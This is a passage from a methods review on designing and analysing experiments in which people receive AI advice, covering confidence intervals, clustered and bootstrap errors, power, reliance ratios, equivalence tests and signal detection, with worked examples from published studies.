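The formula applies to any AI adviser that researchers score on its own, but the 14% and 23% depend on the temperature and the items. Zhou and colleagues ran most models at a temperature of 0.3, which keeps the output fairly stable. W would be larger at a higher temperature, or with more items that the AI gets right about half of the time.

The limit applies to the score of a single system. When researchers compare two versions of an adviser on the same items, the difficulty that both versions share cancels out, and repeated runs can help much more. Suppose each version has W = 0.05 and the true difference between them has a variance across items of only 0.02. With 100 items, the standard error of the difference is √((0.02 + 0.10)/100) ≈ 3.5 points with one run each and √((0.02 + 0.02)/100) = 2.0 points with five. Even so, researchers who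 tune prompts on a small set of items can miss real differences. Zhou and colleagues estimate that they could not reliably detect an effect below about 5 points when comparing two prompts on 99 problems with five runs.

Extra runs don't reduce the uncertainty caused by variation between participants. Researchers also can't rerun a person as they would a model, because people remember the items they have seen. They can rerun a language model that stands in for a participant, but its runs are not a sample of people.

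#### Fifteen runs on two problems

Puranam, Sen and Workiewicz (2025), in *Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?*, compared 199 students with the version of GPT-4 available in September 2024. Both read two stories and then tried to solve a business problem that one of the stories showed how to solve. The researchers ran the model 15 times per condition, which they considered enough because its output varied little.

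Fifteen runs per condition were enough to show that a hint helped GPT-4 on one particular problem, about supplying a factory. GPT-4 used the right analogy in 1 of 15 runs without a hint and in all 15 with one, and the 95% confidence intervals, roughly 0–32% and 78–100%, are far apart. On the other problem, about a misleading training pilot, it succeeded in 14 of 15 runs without a hint and all 15 with one. The hint therefore added 93 percentage points on one problem and 7 on the other. With only two problems, the average gain of 50 points has a standard error of about 43 as an estimate for new problems of this kind.

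Low variation between runs means that W is small, which is a good reason to do few runs. Nearly all the uncertainty then comes from the items, so Puranam and colleagues would have learned more from 15 problems with two runs each. The paper concludes that AI should generate analogies while people evaluate them, but the 199 students worked on the same two problems as the AI, so the evidence about both AI and people comes from only two problems.

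### Frozen and resampled advice

In an experiment with people, researchers also decide which run's output each participant sees. They can freeze the advice by saving one output per item and showing it to everyone, or resample it by running the AI again for each participant.

If the advice is frozen, one unlucky output misleads everyone who relies on it. Suppose that, in the two-group example with 20 items, a quarter of the variation in the effect across items comes from the AI being right on some runs and wrong on others. Resampling the advice, with 100 runs per item, averages over this source of variation and lowers the standard error from 3.9 points to 3.5. Doubling the number of items would lower it more.

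| Advice | What the experiment can support |
|---|---|
| One saved output per item | The effect of these outputs. With many items, and an analysis that lets the effect vary between them, also the effect of the model's advice on new items |
| Several saved outputs per item, assigned at random | Also the effect of the model's typical advice on these items |
| A new output for each participant | The same, averaged over more runs |
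| Live conversation | The effect of access to the system, for people who use it as these participants did |

If the advice is frozen, so that every participant sees the same saved output for an item, researchers can easily score the AI alone by marking those outputs. But they can't tell how the model's advice on the same 20 items would affect people in another run, which might give the opposite answer. Saving about five outputs per item and assigning them to participants at random solves this with little extra work. Researchers can then estimate how much the effect of the advice depends on the run, and they can still mark every output.

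He and colleagues went further and also fixed how often the advice was right: on four of the six questions in each set.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) let participants put their own questions to ChatGPT while they worked, so each had a different conversation. If a participant failed, nobody could tell whether ChatGPT would have given better answers on another run or whether the participant had asked poor questions. The comparison can still support a claim about the effect of access to ChatGPT, which includes people's skill at asking, but not a claim about any particular piece of advice. Researchers also need to fix the model version where they can, because if the company updates it partway through, participants will not all have used the same system.

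### Why power computed afterwards adds nothing

When a result isn't significant, researchers sometimes calculate the power of the finished study by assuming that the true effect equals the observed one. *The Abuse of Power* (2001), by John Hoenig and Dennis Heisey, explains that this is a problem because, for a given test and threshold, the observed power depends only on the p-value.

| p-value | Observed power at the 5% level |
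|---|---|
| 0.005 | 80% |
| 0.05 | 50% |
| 0.20 | 25% |
| 0.50 | 10% |
| 0.85 | 5.4% |

A non-significant result always has an observed power of about 50% or less, so calling the study underpowered on this basis only repeats that the result was not significant. Hoenig and Heisey showed that higher observed power means a smaller p-value and therefore more evidence against "no effect". Some researchers make the opposite inference, treating a non-significant result with higher observed power as better evidence that there is no effect.

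Xu and colleagues, for example, reported an observed power of 5.4% for the comparison between their hybrid of people and AI and the AI itself. This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.85, the result of a test that treats the hybrid and the AI as having answered separate sets of 952 questions. They answered the same questions and differed in correctness on only 14. A test that accounts for this gives a p-value of about 0.29 and an observed power of 19%. Readers can't use either power figure to judge whether the study was large enough.

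Xu and colleagues planned their study to detect a 1.6-point gain with 90% power. The items left after the split give about 73% power for that gain, so the study still had a reasonable chance of detecting it.

### Should small studies test or describe?

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* uses a significance threshold of 0.005 for novel causal claims because early studies in a young field set precedents, researchers have many ways to adjust an analysis, and companies and governments may use the results to decide whether a system is safe to deploy. The guidelines allow a looser threshold for direct replications and for preregistered studies with more than 1,000 people per group.

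A stricter significance threshold reduces the share of significant results that are false, but it requires more participants. Suppose one in ten tested effects is real and studies have 80% power. Out of 1,000 tests at the 0.05 level, 80 find a real effect and 45 are false positives, so 36% of the significant results are false. At 0.005, with the same power, there are 80 true findings and about 5 false ones. Keeping the power at 80% takes 70% more participants, so the experiment planned for a 5-point difference would need 273 people per group instead of 161. With 161, its power would fall to about 50%.

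Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that studies like theirs should not aim for statistical significance. They wanted to know whether AI can give an untrained person practical laboratory skills, an effect known as uplift, because the need for such skills is one of the main barriers to making biological weapons. At Los Alamos National Laboratory, ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make harmless bacteria produce proinsulin, a precursor of insulin. All ten had the internet, and five also had ChatGPT o1. The work took three days, and anyone who failed could try again.

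| | Internet only | Internet and ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three days at the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Completed all three days within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Proinsulin confirmed in the sample | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

With five people per group, an exact test cannot meet the 0.005 threshold. Even if everyone with ChatGPT had succeeded and everyone without it had failed, p would be 0.008. Romero-Severson and colleagues think formal testing would be unsuitable even in larger studies, because people differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and success is too hard to measure. They also say that regulators do not currently need a single yes or no, and that a detailed record of where people get stuck is more useful because it can suggest safeguards. In early trials, a version of ChatGPT that used video and voice kept telling volunteers to press a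 red button on machines that had none. The researchers infer that a model that refused to explain how to operate laboratory equipment might hinder a malicious novice.

Following the same approach, they suggest making the group with AI about as large as 1 divided by the probability that a malicious user would give up after a failure. If that probability is 1%, they suggest at least 100 people, so that researchers have a chance of seeing uplift that occurs about 1% of the time. But 100 people give only a 63% chance of seeing such an event at least once, and a 95% chance requires about 300 people.

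The case for description is strong when a finding needs no comparison. One volunteer searching for a nonexistent button is enough to show that the model can direct people to one. The case is weaker for uplift, which is a difference between people with and without AI. Variation in aptitude and motivation makes uplift harder to measure, but random assignment and larger groups address this problem. Romero-Severson and colleagues call their results consistent with uplift, but the 95% confidence interval for the 40-point gap at the first attempt runs from roughly −16 to +73 points, so the results are also consistent with no uplift.

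The more convincing objection to a strict threshold is that few laboratories could run the studies it requires for every new model. If ChatGPT raised the success rate from 20% to 40%, researchers would need about 80 people per group to detect it at the 0.05 level and about 134 at 0.005, and an observer would have to watch each of them for days. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that several institutions run one large study together and use what they learn to design tests that need fewer resources. Their disagreement with the guidelines is smaller than the thresholds suggest, since the guidelines recommend treating p-values as a scale of evidence and recording how people use the AI, and Romero-Severson and colleagues accept that larger studies are better. A ten-person pilot is a good way to find out what to measure and where people fail, but its data are then development data, and a claim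 that AI raises the success rate has to be tested on a new and much larger group.

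## How should the confidence interval be computed?

The right interval depends on what the researchers sampled. If an AI answers 200 questions once each, the interval has to allow for a new study using different questions. If 80 people judge 20 shared scans, it has to allow for a new study using different people and different scans.

| Data | Suitable interval |
|---|---|
| One AI, one answer per item | Wilson interval |
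| Two AI advisers scored on the same items | Paired interval |
| Several runs per item, or several questions about one document | Clustered standard error |
| People who judge shared items | Two-way clustering, a bootstrap over participants and items, or a mixed-effects model |
| Few participants or few items | Hierarchical Bayesian model |

Much of the current practice in language-model evaluation goes back to *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which proposed treating the questions in a test as a sample from a larger, unseen population. Miller justifies the usual interval, 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, with the central limit theorem (CLT), which implies that the average of many independent observations is approximately normal. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) agrees that scores need error bars but objects to computing them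 this way when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions.

### One proportion

Suppose an AI adviser answers 18 of 20 questions correctly. The usual formula gives an interval from 76.9% to 103.1%, although no score can exceed 100%. If the adviser answers all 20 correctly, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that 20 questions are enough to be certain it never makes mistakes.

The Wilson interval avoids both problems. It contains every true value p for which the observed score would lie within 1.96 standard errors, using the standard error that p itself implies. For an observed proportion p̂ out of N, with z = 1.96, this gives

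interval = [ p̂ + z²/(2N) ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/N + z²/(4N²) ) ] / (1 + z²/N).

For 18 out of 20 the Wilson interval runs from 69.9% to 97.2%, and for 20 out of 20 from 83.9% to 100%.

Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions with a known true accuracy. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Intervals from the ordinary bootstrap, which resamples the questions, also contained it less than 95% of the time, while the Wilson interval came close to 95% even in small tests.

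The Wilson interval assumes independent answers, so it suits an AI's score on separate items with one run each, or the number of people who completed a single task. It is unsuitable for 800 decisions by 40 people, because decisions by the same person are not independent.

### The same items scored twice

When two advisers answer the same items, researchers should calculate the difference on each item and then the standard error of those differences. For right-or-wrong answers, only the items on which exactly one adviser is right matter. If A alone is right on b of N items and B alone on c, the difference is (b − c)/N and

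standard error = √( b + c − (b − c)²/N ) / N.

Suppose A answers 150 of 200 items correctly and B answers 140. A alone is right on 20 items and B alone on 10. The gap is 5 points with a standard error of 2.7, so the interval runs from −0.3 to +10.3. Treating the scores as if they came from separate sets of items would raise the standard error to 4.5 points and widen the interval to −3.7 to +13.7. Comparing the models on the same items is more precise because different models tend to get the same questions wrong, and Miller calls this gain in precision free.

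Pairing works with people too. If each participant judges some items with advice and others without, each participant's gain from advice is one observation, and differences in general skill cancel out. The analysis still has to account for differences between items separately.

### Clustered standard errors

Answers about the same document, or from the same person, form a cluster. To calculate a clustered standard error, researchers subtract the overall average from every score, add up these deviations within each cluster, square each cluster's total, and add the squares:

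standard error = √( Σ over clusters of (total deviation in the cluster)² ) / N.

If deviations within a cluster tend to have the same sign, they add up instead of cancelling, and the standard error grows. Miller found that the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages.

Repeated runs of an AI form clusters as well. In the programming experiment by Zhou and colleagues, an interval that pooled all five runs per problem was about half as wide as it should have been for a claim about new problems, and about twice as wide as necessary for a claim about only the 99 problems tested. With suitable intervals, the data could not separate 12 of the 15 pairs of models ranked next to each other.

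When data are clustered by participant, the clusters can be very unequal in size. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) analyzed 15,472 plays by 228 people who played the card game Hanabi with an AI partner. Two of these people supplied 53% of the plays. An average over plays is therefore about as sensitive to individual habits as an equally weighted average of seven people. To account for this, Fukushima and colleagues resampled participants and also reported averages that weighted every participant equally.

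Clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are few clusters. Didenko and colleagues cite a usual minimum of about 50 clusters. They also cite false-positive rates of 8–12%, instead of 5%, when there are only 11 to 20 clusters.

### One data set, three intervals

In an invented experiment, 40 people judge 20 items without advice and another 40 judge the same items with advice from an AI. The AI is right on 16 of the items. All items in the same row of the table have the same result.

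| Items | Right without advice | Right with advice | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 with correct advice | 28 of 40 people | 34 of 40 people | +15 points |
| 4 with wrong advice | 28 of 40 people | 16 of 40 people | −30 points |

Accuracy is 70% without advice and 76% with it, a gain of 6 points. Without advice, half of the participants get 11 items right and the other half 17. With advice, 18 participants get 13 right and 22 get 17.

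1. **Naive.** Treat the 800 decisions in each group as independent. The standard error is √(0.70 × 0.30/800 + 0.76 × 0.24/800) ≈ 2.2 points.
2. **By participant.** Use one average score per person. These scores have standard deviations of 15.2 points without advice and 10.1 with it, so the standard error is √(15.2²/40 + 10.1²/40) ≈ 2.9 points.
3. **By participant and item.** The 20 item gains have a standard deviation of 18.5 points, which gives a standard error of 18.5/√20 ≈ 4.1 points. Add the squares of the participant and item figures. Both include the noise in single decisions, so subtract the square of the naive figure once: √(2.9² + 4.1² − 2.2²) ≈ 4.5 points.

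| Method | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 2.2 points | +1.7 to +10.3 |
| By participant | 2.9 points | +0.4 to +11.6 |
| By participant and item | 4.5 points | −2.9 to +14.9 |

The naive interval makes the gain look well established. The interval by participant is suitable if the claim concerns only these 20 items. The interval for new people and new items includes a small loss, and even this interval is probably too narrow because there are only 20 items. Replacing 1.96 with 2.09, the value from the t-distribution for 20 observations, widens it to −3.5 to +15.5.

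### Resampling participants and items

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data with replacement. Miller considers it unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the estimate is complicated. Experiments with people often meet both conditions, since participants and items are crossed and measures such as reliance are ratios. The suitable version is the pigeonhole bootstrap:

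1. Draw as many participants as each condition had, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw the items the same way, and use the same draw of items for every condition.
3. Count each decision A × B times if its participant came up A times and its item B times.
4. Recalculate the result, such as the difference in accuracy.
5. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

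*Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) illustrates the procedure with people who respond to a shared list of words. Researchers don't have to model the variance components to use it. In *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, Owen (2007) showed that the procedure still gives reasonable results when many row-column combinations are missing and variances are unequal.

*Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (Owen and Eckles, 2011) reports Peter McCullagh's earlier proof that no bootstrap gives exactly the right variance for crossed data. The pigeonhole bootstrap usually makes the standard error slightly too large, because it counts the residual noise about three times. In the earlier example with 100 people per group and 20 items, it would give a standard error of about 4.2 points instead of 3.9.

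*Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) used this method to compare people's judgments of images with those of AI models. The researchers resampled both participants and scenes for their main results that depended on human ratings, and only scenes for results that depended on the models alone. They used the same draws for all models and conditions, which keeps the comparisons paired.

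### A hierarchical Bayesian model for small samples

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution for the unknown quantities before seeing the data, and updates it using the data. The resulting 95% credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value if the model and the prior are right. For 18 correct answers out of 20, a prior that treats all accuracies as equally likely gives an interval of 69.6% to 97.0%, nearly the same as the Wilson interval.

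For clustered answers, Bowyer and colleagues use a hierarchical model, in which each cluster has its own accuracy and these accuracies vary around an overall one:

- The overall accuracy θ can be anything from 0 to 1, with equal probability.
- A number d, drawn from a Gamma(1, 1) distribution, determines how similar the clusters are.
- Each cluster's accuracy comes from a Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ)) distribution, which has average θ and is narrower when d is large.
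- Each answer in the cluster is right with that cluster's probability.

A computer draws thousands of pairs of θ and d from the prior and weights each pair by how probable it makes the observed number of correct answers in every cluster. The middle 95% of the weighted θ values is the credible interval. Of the methods Bowyer and colleagues tried in simulations of clustered questions, only this one had the right coverage at every sample size. Clustered standard errors gave intervals with coverage that was too low in small tests.

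This comparison favors the Bayesian method because the main simulations drew the true accuracies from the same prior that the analysis used, which guarantees that a Bayesian interval has the right average coverage. Bowyer and colleagues also tested priors that did not match, and found that the Bayesian intervals' coverage was generally still at least as good as that of the normal approximation.

An experiment with people needs a larger model because responses are clustered by both participant and item. Researchers can use the terms of the mixed-effects model, including a separate effect of advice for each item, and add a prior for each variance component. With only six items, as in the sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, the prior for variation between items can change the interval substantially. Researchers should therefore report the interval under several reasonable priors.

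### Which advice carries over to people?

Miller's advice to cluster and to pair applies here, but his formulas handle only one kind of cluster, and experiments with people usually have two. Bowyer and colleagues' warning about small samples also applies, since 2,000 decisions about 20 scans can be a small sample. But the normal approximation is less of a problem for participants' average scores, because an average over 20 items varies much more smoothly than a single right-or-wrong answer. With a few dozen participants per condition, a t-interval on these averages usually works well for claims about the same items.

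*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a Python library that implements many of these methods, including Wilson intervals, paired tests and a clustered bootstrap, in a few commands. Chandrahas checks the library's routines against independent calculations. The standard table has columns for the item, the model, the score and, optionally, the run and the subset of the test, but none for participants. The clustered bootstrap resamples only one kind of cluster. Researchers can use the library to score the AI alone or to compare two advisers. To compare people with and without advice, they need a mixed-effects model or a bootstrap that resamples both participants and items.

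### The better of two noisy scores

The baseline for complementarity is the score of people alone or the AI alone, whichever is higher. Guo and colleagues define it with expected scores, but researchers only have observed ones. The larger of two noisy scores is too high on average, as is the highest observed score among several interfaces.

Suppose people alone and the AI alone both have a true accuracy of 70%, with independent standard errors of 3 points. The standard error of the difference between them is s = √(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 points, and the higher score averages 70 + 0.4 × 4.2 ≈ 71.7%. If people with AI also have a true accuracy of 70%, they will appear to lose 1.7 points. When the true scores differ by D, the bias is

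bias = s φ(D/s) − D Φ(−D/s),

where φ and Φ are the height of the bell curve and the area to its left. It falls to 0.6 points when the two baselines are 3 points apart and to less than 0.2 when they are 6 points apart. The problem is therefore worst when people and AI are about equally good, which is also when combining them looks most promising. Averaging many experiments does not help if researchers pick the higher score in each one, because every experiment contributes the same upward bias to the baseline.

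The simplest remedy is to test people with AI against each baseline separately and to claim complementarity only if they do significantly better than both. Suppose people with AI score 78%, people alone 70% and the AI alone 73%, each with an independent standard error of 2 points. The gain over people alone is 8 points (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 13.5) and the gain over the AI alone is 5 points (−0.5 to 10.5). Because the second interval includes zero, the experiment supports augmentation but not complementarity.

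The two tests need no correction for multiple comparisons, because both have to succeed. If people with AI are truly no better than the AI, a false claim of complementarity requires a false positive in the test against the AI. However, requiring both tests to succeed lowers power. If each test has 80% power, the chance that both succeed is between about 64% and 80%.

Researchers can also use development data to decide which baseline is stronger, then compare only with that one in held-out data. This removes the upward bias, but if they choose the weaker baseline by mistake, the test becomes too easy. Scoring people and AI on the same items also reduces the bias. If the errors of the two scores have a correlation of 0.5, the bias at a tie falls from 1.7 to 1.2 points. The bootstrap does not remove the bias, because taking the higher score in every resample adds the same kind of bias again.

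### Reliance ratios

Reliance measures often use only the items on which the person and the AI first disagreed. Raees and Papangelis found two such ratios in nearly half of the 22 studies they reviewed:

- **Relative AI reliance:** of the items on which the person was wrong and the AI right, the share on which the person switched to the right answer. Ten studies used it.
- **Relative self-reliance:** of the items on which the person was right and the AI wrong, the share on which the person kept the right answer. Nine studies used it.

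In the earlier example with 100 items, the person kept the right answer on 9 of the 16 items with wrong advice, so relative self-reliance was 56%. The Wilson interval is wide, from 33% to 77%, because it is based on those 16 items rather than all 100.

Most experiments have fewer. Suppose there are 20 items, the AI is wrong on four, and people are right 70% of the time by themselves. Participants then have an average of only 2.8 items that count towards relative self-reliance. About 8% of participants have one such item or none, so their ratio is 0%, 100% or undefined.

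Researchers can average these ratios across people or pool everyone's items into one ratio. If one person keeps the right answer on 1 of 1 items and another on 3 of 9, the average is 67%, while the pooled ratio is 4 of 10, or 40%. The average describes a typical person, but it gives someone with a single item as much weight as someone with many, and it leaves out everyone whose ratio is undefined. The pooled ratio describes a typical disagreement and gives more weight to people with many of them. Researchers should choose one before seeing the data.

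For the pooled ratio r, let aᵢ be the number of times that participant i kept the right answer and bᵢ the number of opportunities. The standard error from variation between participants is approximately

standard error = √( Σ (aᵢ − r bᵢ)² ) / Σ bᵢ.

This allows for different denominators but treats the items as fixed. In the example, all the evidence on relative self-reliance comes from the four items with wrong advice. If the ratio has a standard deviation of 20 points across such items, that variation alone contributes a standard error of 20/√4 = 10 points, however many people take part.

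The pigeonhole bootstrap covers both sources if researchers recalculate the ratio in every draw. *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) proves that this method works in large samples for smooth functions of the data as well as for averages. Four items are not a large sample, though, and about 1% of the draws would contain none of them. Researchers who fixed the number of wrong answers in advance should resample items with right and wrong advice separately. It is better to include more items on which the AI is wrong.

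The denominators can also differ between conditions. If a tutorial makes people's first answers more accurate, the items they still get wrong will tend to be harder. A change in relative AI reliance could then reflect this change in items rather than in how people respond to advice.

### Several comparisons

Comparing five versions of AI advice with one control creates five chances of a false positive. Holm's method keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%. Researchers sort the p-values from smallest to largest, compare the smallest with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4, and so on, and stop at the first p-value above its threshold. Only the results before it count as significant. The Benjamini-Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results to 5%. Researchers compare the k-th smallest p-value with 0.05 × k/5, find the largest p-value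 at or below its threshold, and count that result and all those with smaller p-values as significant.

| p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold | Significant under |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.0100 | 0.01 | Both |
| 0.012 | 0.0125 | 0.02 | Both |
| 0.028 | 0.0167 | 0.03 | Benjamini-Hochberg only |
| 0.045 | 0.0250 | 0.04 | Neither |
| 0.200 | 0.0500 | 0.05 | Neither |

Holm's method suits a final test where one false claim would be a serious problem, while Benjamini-Hochberg suits a search for versions worth testing again. A simple way to correct confidence intervals for five comparisons is to report 99% intervals, which extend 2.58 standard errors on each side of the estimate.

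The correction for multiple comparisons has to include every comparison the researchers made, even if they report only some. Chandrahas reanalyzed the published scores of nine older language models on a test with 14,042 questions. Ranking nine models involves 36 pairwise comparisons. Three of the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking had uncorrected p-values of roughly 0.02 to 0.03 and were not significant after Holm's correction. Only total scores were public, so Chandrahas used an unpaired test. A paired test might have separated more of the models.

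### Showing that two conditions are about equal

Researchers comparing two conditions should report the confidence interval for the difference, because readers sometimes conclude that conditions are equal when their separate intervals overlap. Suppose one condition scores 70% and the other 76%, each with an independent standard error of 2 points. Their 95% intervals, 66.1–73.9% and 72.1–79.9%, overlap. But the standard error of the difference is 2.8 points, and its 95% interval runs from 0.5 to 11.5 points. This excludes zero, so the difference is statistically significant. When both conditions have the same standard error, a gap of 2.8 times that standard error is significant, but the separate intervals overlap until the gap reaches 3.9 times.

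A confidence interval that includes zero does not show that the true difference is zero. An equivalence test can support a claim of no important difference. Before seeing the data, the researchers choose lower and upper margins, the largest differences in each direction that would not matter in practice. They then test whether the true difference is above the lower margin and whether it is below the upper one, each at the 5% level. Both tests are significant exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the margins.

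For example, a bank might decide that a difference of less than 3 points between two advisers doesn't matter. If the observed difference is 0.5 points with a standard error of 1.2, the 90% interval runs from −1.5 to +2.5, which is within 3 points of zero and so supports equivalence. With a standard error of 2.5, the interval runs from −3.6 to +4.6, and the bank can't conclude either that the advisers differ or that they are equivalent. The bank would need about 490 people per group for an 80% chance of showing equivalence on a fixed set of items, if participants' scores have a standard deviation of 16 points and the advisers are truly equal.

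In the hybrid study by Xu and colleagues, the gain of 0.4 points over the AI alone was not significant, and its 90% interval runs from about −0.2 to +1.1 points. If differences smaller than 2 points are treated as unimportant, the data support the stronger conclusion that adding people's answers made no important difference on questions of this kind. Xu and colleagues did not set such a margin in advance, so a new study would have to confirm this conclusion.

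## What does a single average hide?

A confidence interval shows how far chance could have moved an average, but not which errors people made or on which items. Two versions of AI advice can produce the same accuracy even if one leads doctors to miss tumours and the other leads them to report tumours that aren't there.

### Equal accuracy, different errors

Suppose doctors judge 100 scans with each version of the advice, and 50 of the scans show a tumour.

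| | Tumours found | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice A | 30 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 70% |
| Advice B | 40 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 70% |

Signal detection theory describes these results with two numbers. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well people tell the two kinds of scan apart. The criterion, c, measures response bias, or how much evidence people require before they say yes. Both depend on the hit rate H (the share of tumours found) and the false-alarm rate F:

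d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so Z(50%) is 0 and Z(84%) is about 1. With advice A, d′ = 0.25 + 0.84 = 1.09 and c = 0.29. With advice B, d′ is again 1.09 but c is −0.29. The doctors tell the scans apart equally well with either, but with B they report a tumour on weaker evidence. If a missed tumour does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, the 20 missed tumours and 10 false alarms with A do 20 × 10 + 10 = 210 units of harm, while the 10 missed tumours and 20 false alarms with B do 10 × 10 + 20 = 120.

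In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) looked for such a difference among 290 people in the UK. Participants saw sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present, in ten training trials with feedback and ten test trials without it. The advice came from saved GPT-4 outputs that were right 70% of the time. Accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the five conditions, but the criterion shifted. The intervals below are calculated from their standard errors of 0.06.

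| Condition | Criterion compared with no AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 | −0.31 to −0.07 |
| Recommendation with explanation | −0.34 | −0.46 to −0.22 |
| Recommendation with tools for exploring alternatives | −0.21 | −0.33 to −0.09 |
| Tools for exploring the evidence, no recommendation | −0.09 | −0.21 to +0.03 |

People who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to say that the theme was present. Benk and Miller call this shift a hidden bias, but it could be an improvement, depending on how harmful misses are compared with false alarms. Their model's baseline criterion was 1.16, so people without AI were very reluctant to say yes, and people with AI were still reluctant after the largest shift. Benk and Miller don't report hit and false-alarm rates, which would show how many errors of each kind the shift added or removed.

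They also conclude that tools without a recommendation keep people's standards of evidence stable. In the data, this design differs clearly from the recommendation with an explanation. Its gap from the plain recommendation is only 0.10, with a standard error of about 0.06 if the groups were of similar size, so those two designs may not differ.

Their claim that experts are just as susceptible is even weaker. It relies on the finding that knowledge of the task did not predict the criterion, but to test susceptibility they would have to compare the size of the shift between people with more and less knowledge. Also, all their participants were lay people.

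### Good and misleading predictions

An average over items can also combine a large gain with a large loss. In an experiment with about 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, participants reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. They worked without AI, with a predicted probability that the patient would need emergency attention, with annotations on the patient's vital signs, or with both. Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025) identifies the paper as *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, published in *npj Digital Medicine*.

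The experimenters measured how well participants distinguished emergencies from other cases and summarised the results in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025).

| AI predictions | Performance compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Most correct | 53% to 67% better |
| Most misleading | 96% to 120% worse |

A fall of 100% means that participants no longer distinguished emergency patients from the others. A fall of more than 100% means that they were more concerned about the non-emergency patients than the emergency patients. Adding annotations to the predictions did not significantly change the results. The algorithm performed poorly on some cases that participants found easy by themselves, and its misleading predictions led them to get those cases wrong too.

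The average effect depends on how often the predictions are misleading. Take the middle of each range, a gain of 60% and a loss of 108%, and let q be the share of misleading predictions. Then

average change = 60(1 − q) − 108q = 60 − 168q.

| Share of misleading predictions | Average change |
|---|---|
| 0% | +60% |
| 10% | +43% |
| 20% | +26% |
| 36% | 0% |
| 50% | −24% |

With other values from the two ranges, the break-even share lies between 31% and 41%. An experimenter's choice of cases therefore determines the average, and could lead to a report of either benefit or harm from the same tool.

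The formula is only a rough guide for a hospital. It treats every prediction as one of the two extremes, although most predictions from a real system would fall between them. It also assumes that nurses would not change how they respond to a given prediction if the AI erred more often, but they might learn to ignore the AI. With ten cases in total, the figures for good and misleading predictions each depend on only a few patients.

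Even so, results split by the quality of the advice are much more useful than their average. A hospital can combine the split results with its own AI's error rate and give more weight to the patients for whom an error would be fatal. If 10% of the predictions were misleading, the average gain would be 43%, but for one patient in ten the nurses would do far worse than without the AI.

### When is a loss a human error?

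Researchers who find such a loss often conclude that people relied on the AI too much. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that this conclusion requires a comparison with the score a rational person would get with the same information. If participants don't have enough information to work out the best decision, even in principle, researchers can't conclude from a low score that their judgment was flawed.

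One of their examples is an experiment on booking flights with an AI that predicts delays. In a simplified version, the AI is right about 80% of late flights and 80% of punctual ones, and it predicts that a certain flight will be late. If half of all flights are late, the chance of a delay is 80%. If only one in ten is late, the chance is

0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 31%.

If either mistake loses the same amount of money, a participant should avoid the flight in the first situation and book it in the second. Participants told only that the AI is 80% accurate cannot know which situation applies. Someone who follows the AI and turns out to be wrong has lost money, but may have made a sensible decision.

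Participants also need to know the payoffs. Hullman and colleagues suggest paying participants $0.50 for booking a punctual flight and $0.80 for avoiding a late one, and deducting $1.00 for booking a late flight and $0.50 for avoiding a punctual one. If p is the chance of a delay, booking earns 0.5 − 1.5p on average and avoiding the flight earns −0.5 + 1.3p. Booking is better only when p is below 1/2.8, or about 36%. Avoiding a flight with a 40% chance of delay is therefore the right decision, but researchers who score accuracy would mark it wrong 60% of the time.

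When participants have the necessary information, a loss can arise at four points:

1. They start with a wrong idea of how often flights are late.
2. They misread the AI's prediction or the display.
3. They read it correctly but draw the wrong probability from it.
4. They have the right probability but choose the wrong action.

Misunderstanding the task can contribute to any of these. Each also needs a different remedy. For example, a clearer display would not help someone who misunderstands the payoffs.

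Hullman and colleagues checked 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. Their framework applied to 39, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only seven gave participants enough information in every condition, and another three did so in some conditions. Only seven of the 39 studies used the same scoring rule to analyse decisions and to determine participants' pay. The sample is too old to show how common the problem is now.

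The same criticism applies to the woodpeckers in the bird task by Cabrera and colleagues, where the AI was usually wrong and participants followed it. Participants could have done better by relying on their own judgment, but following an AI with a stated accuracy of 90% was not obviously a mistake.

One objection to giving participants a table of probabilities is that it makes the experiment less realistic, because nurses and loan officers don't get one at work. Researchers can instead let participants learn from feedback after each decision, although this takes many trials. They can also leave the probabilities out and make a narrower claim. Such an experiment can still show that explanations made people follow wrong advice more often, which matters to anyone choosing an interface, but it can't show that those people reasoned badly.

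### Following the AI too often, or on the wrong items

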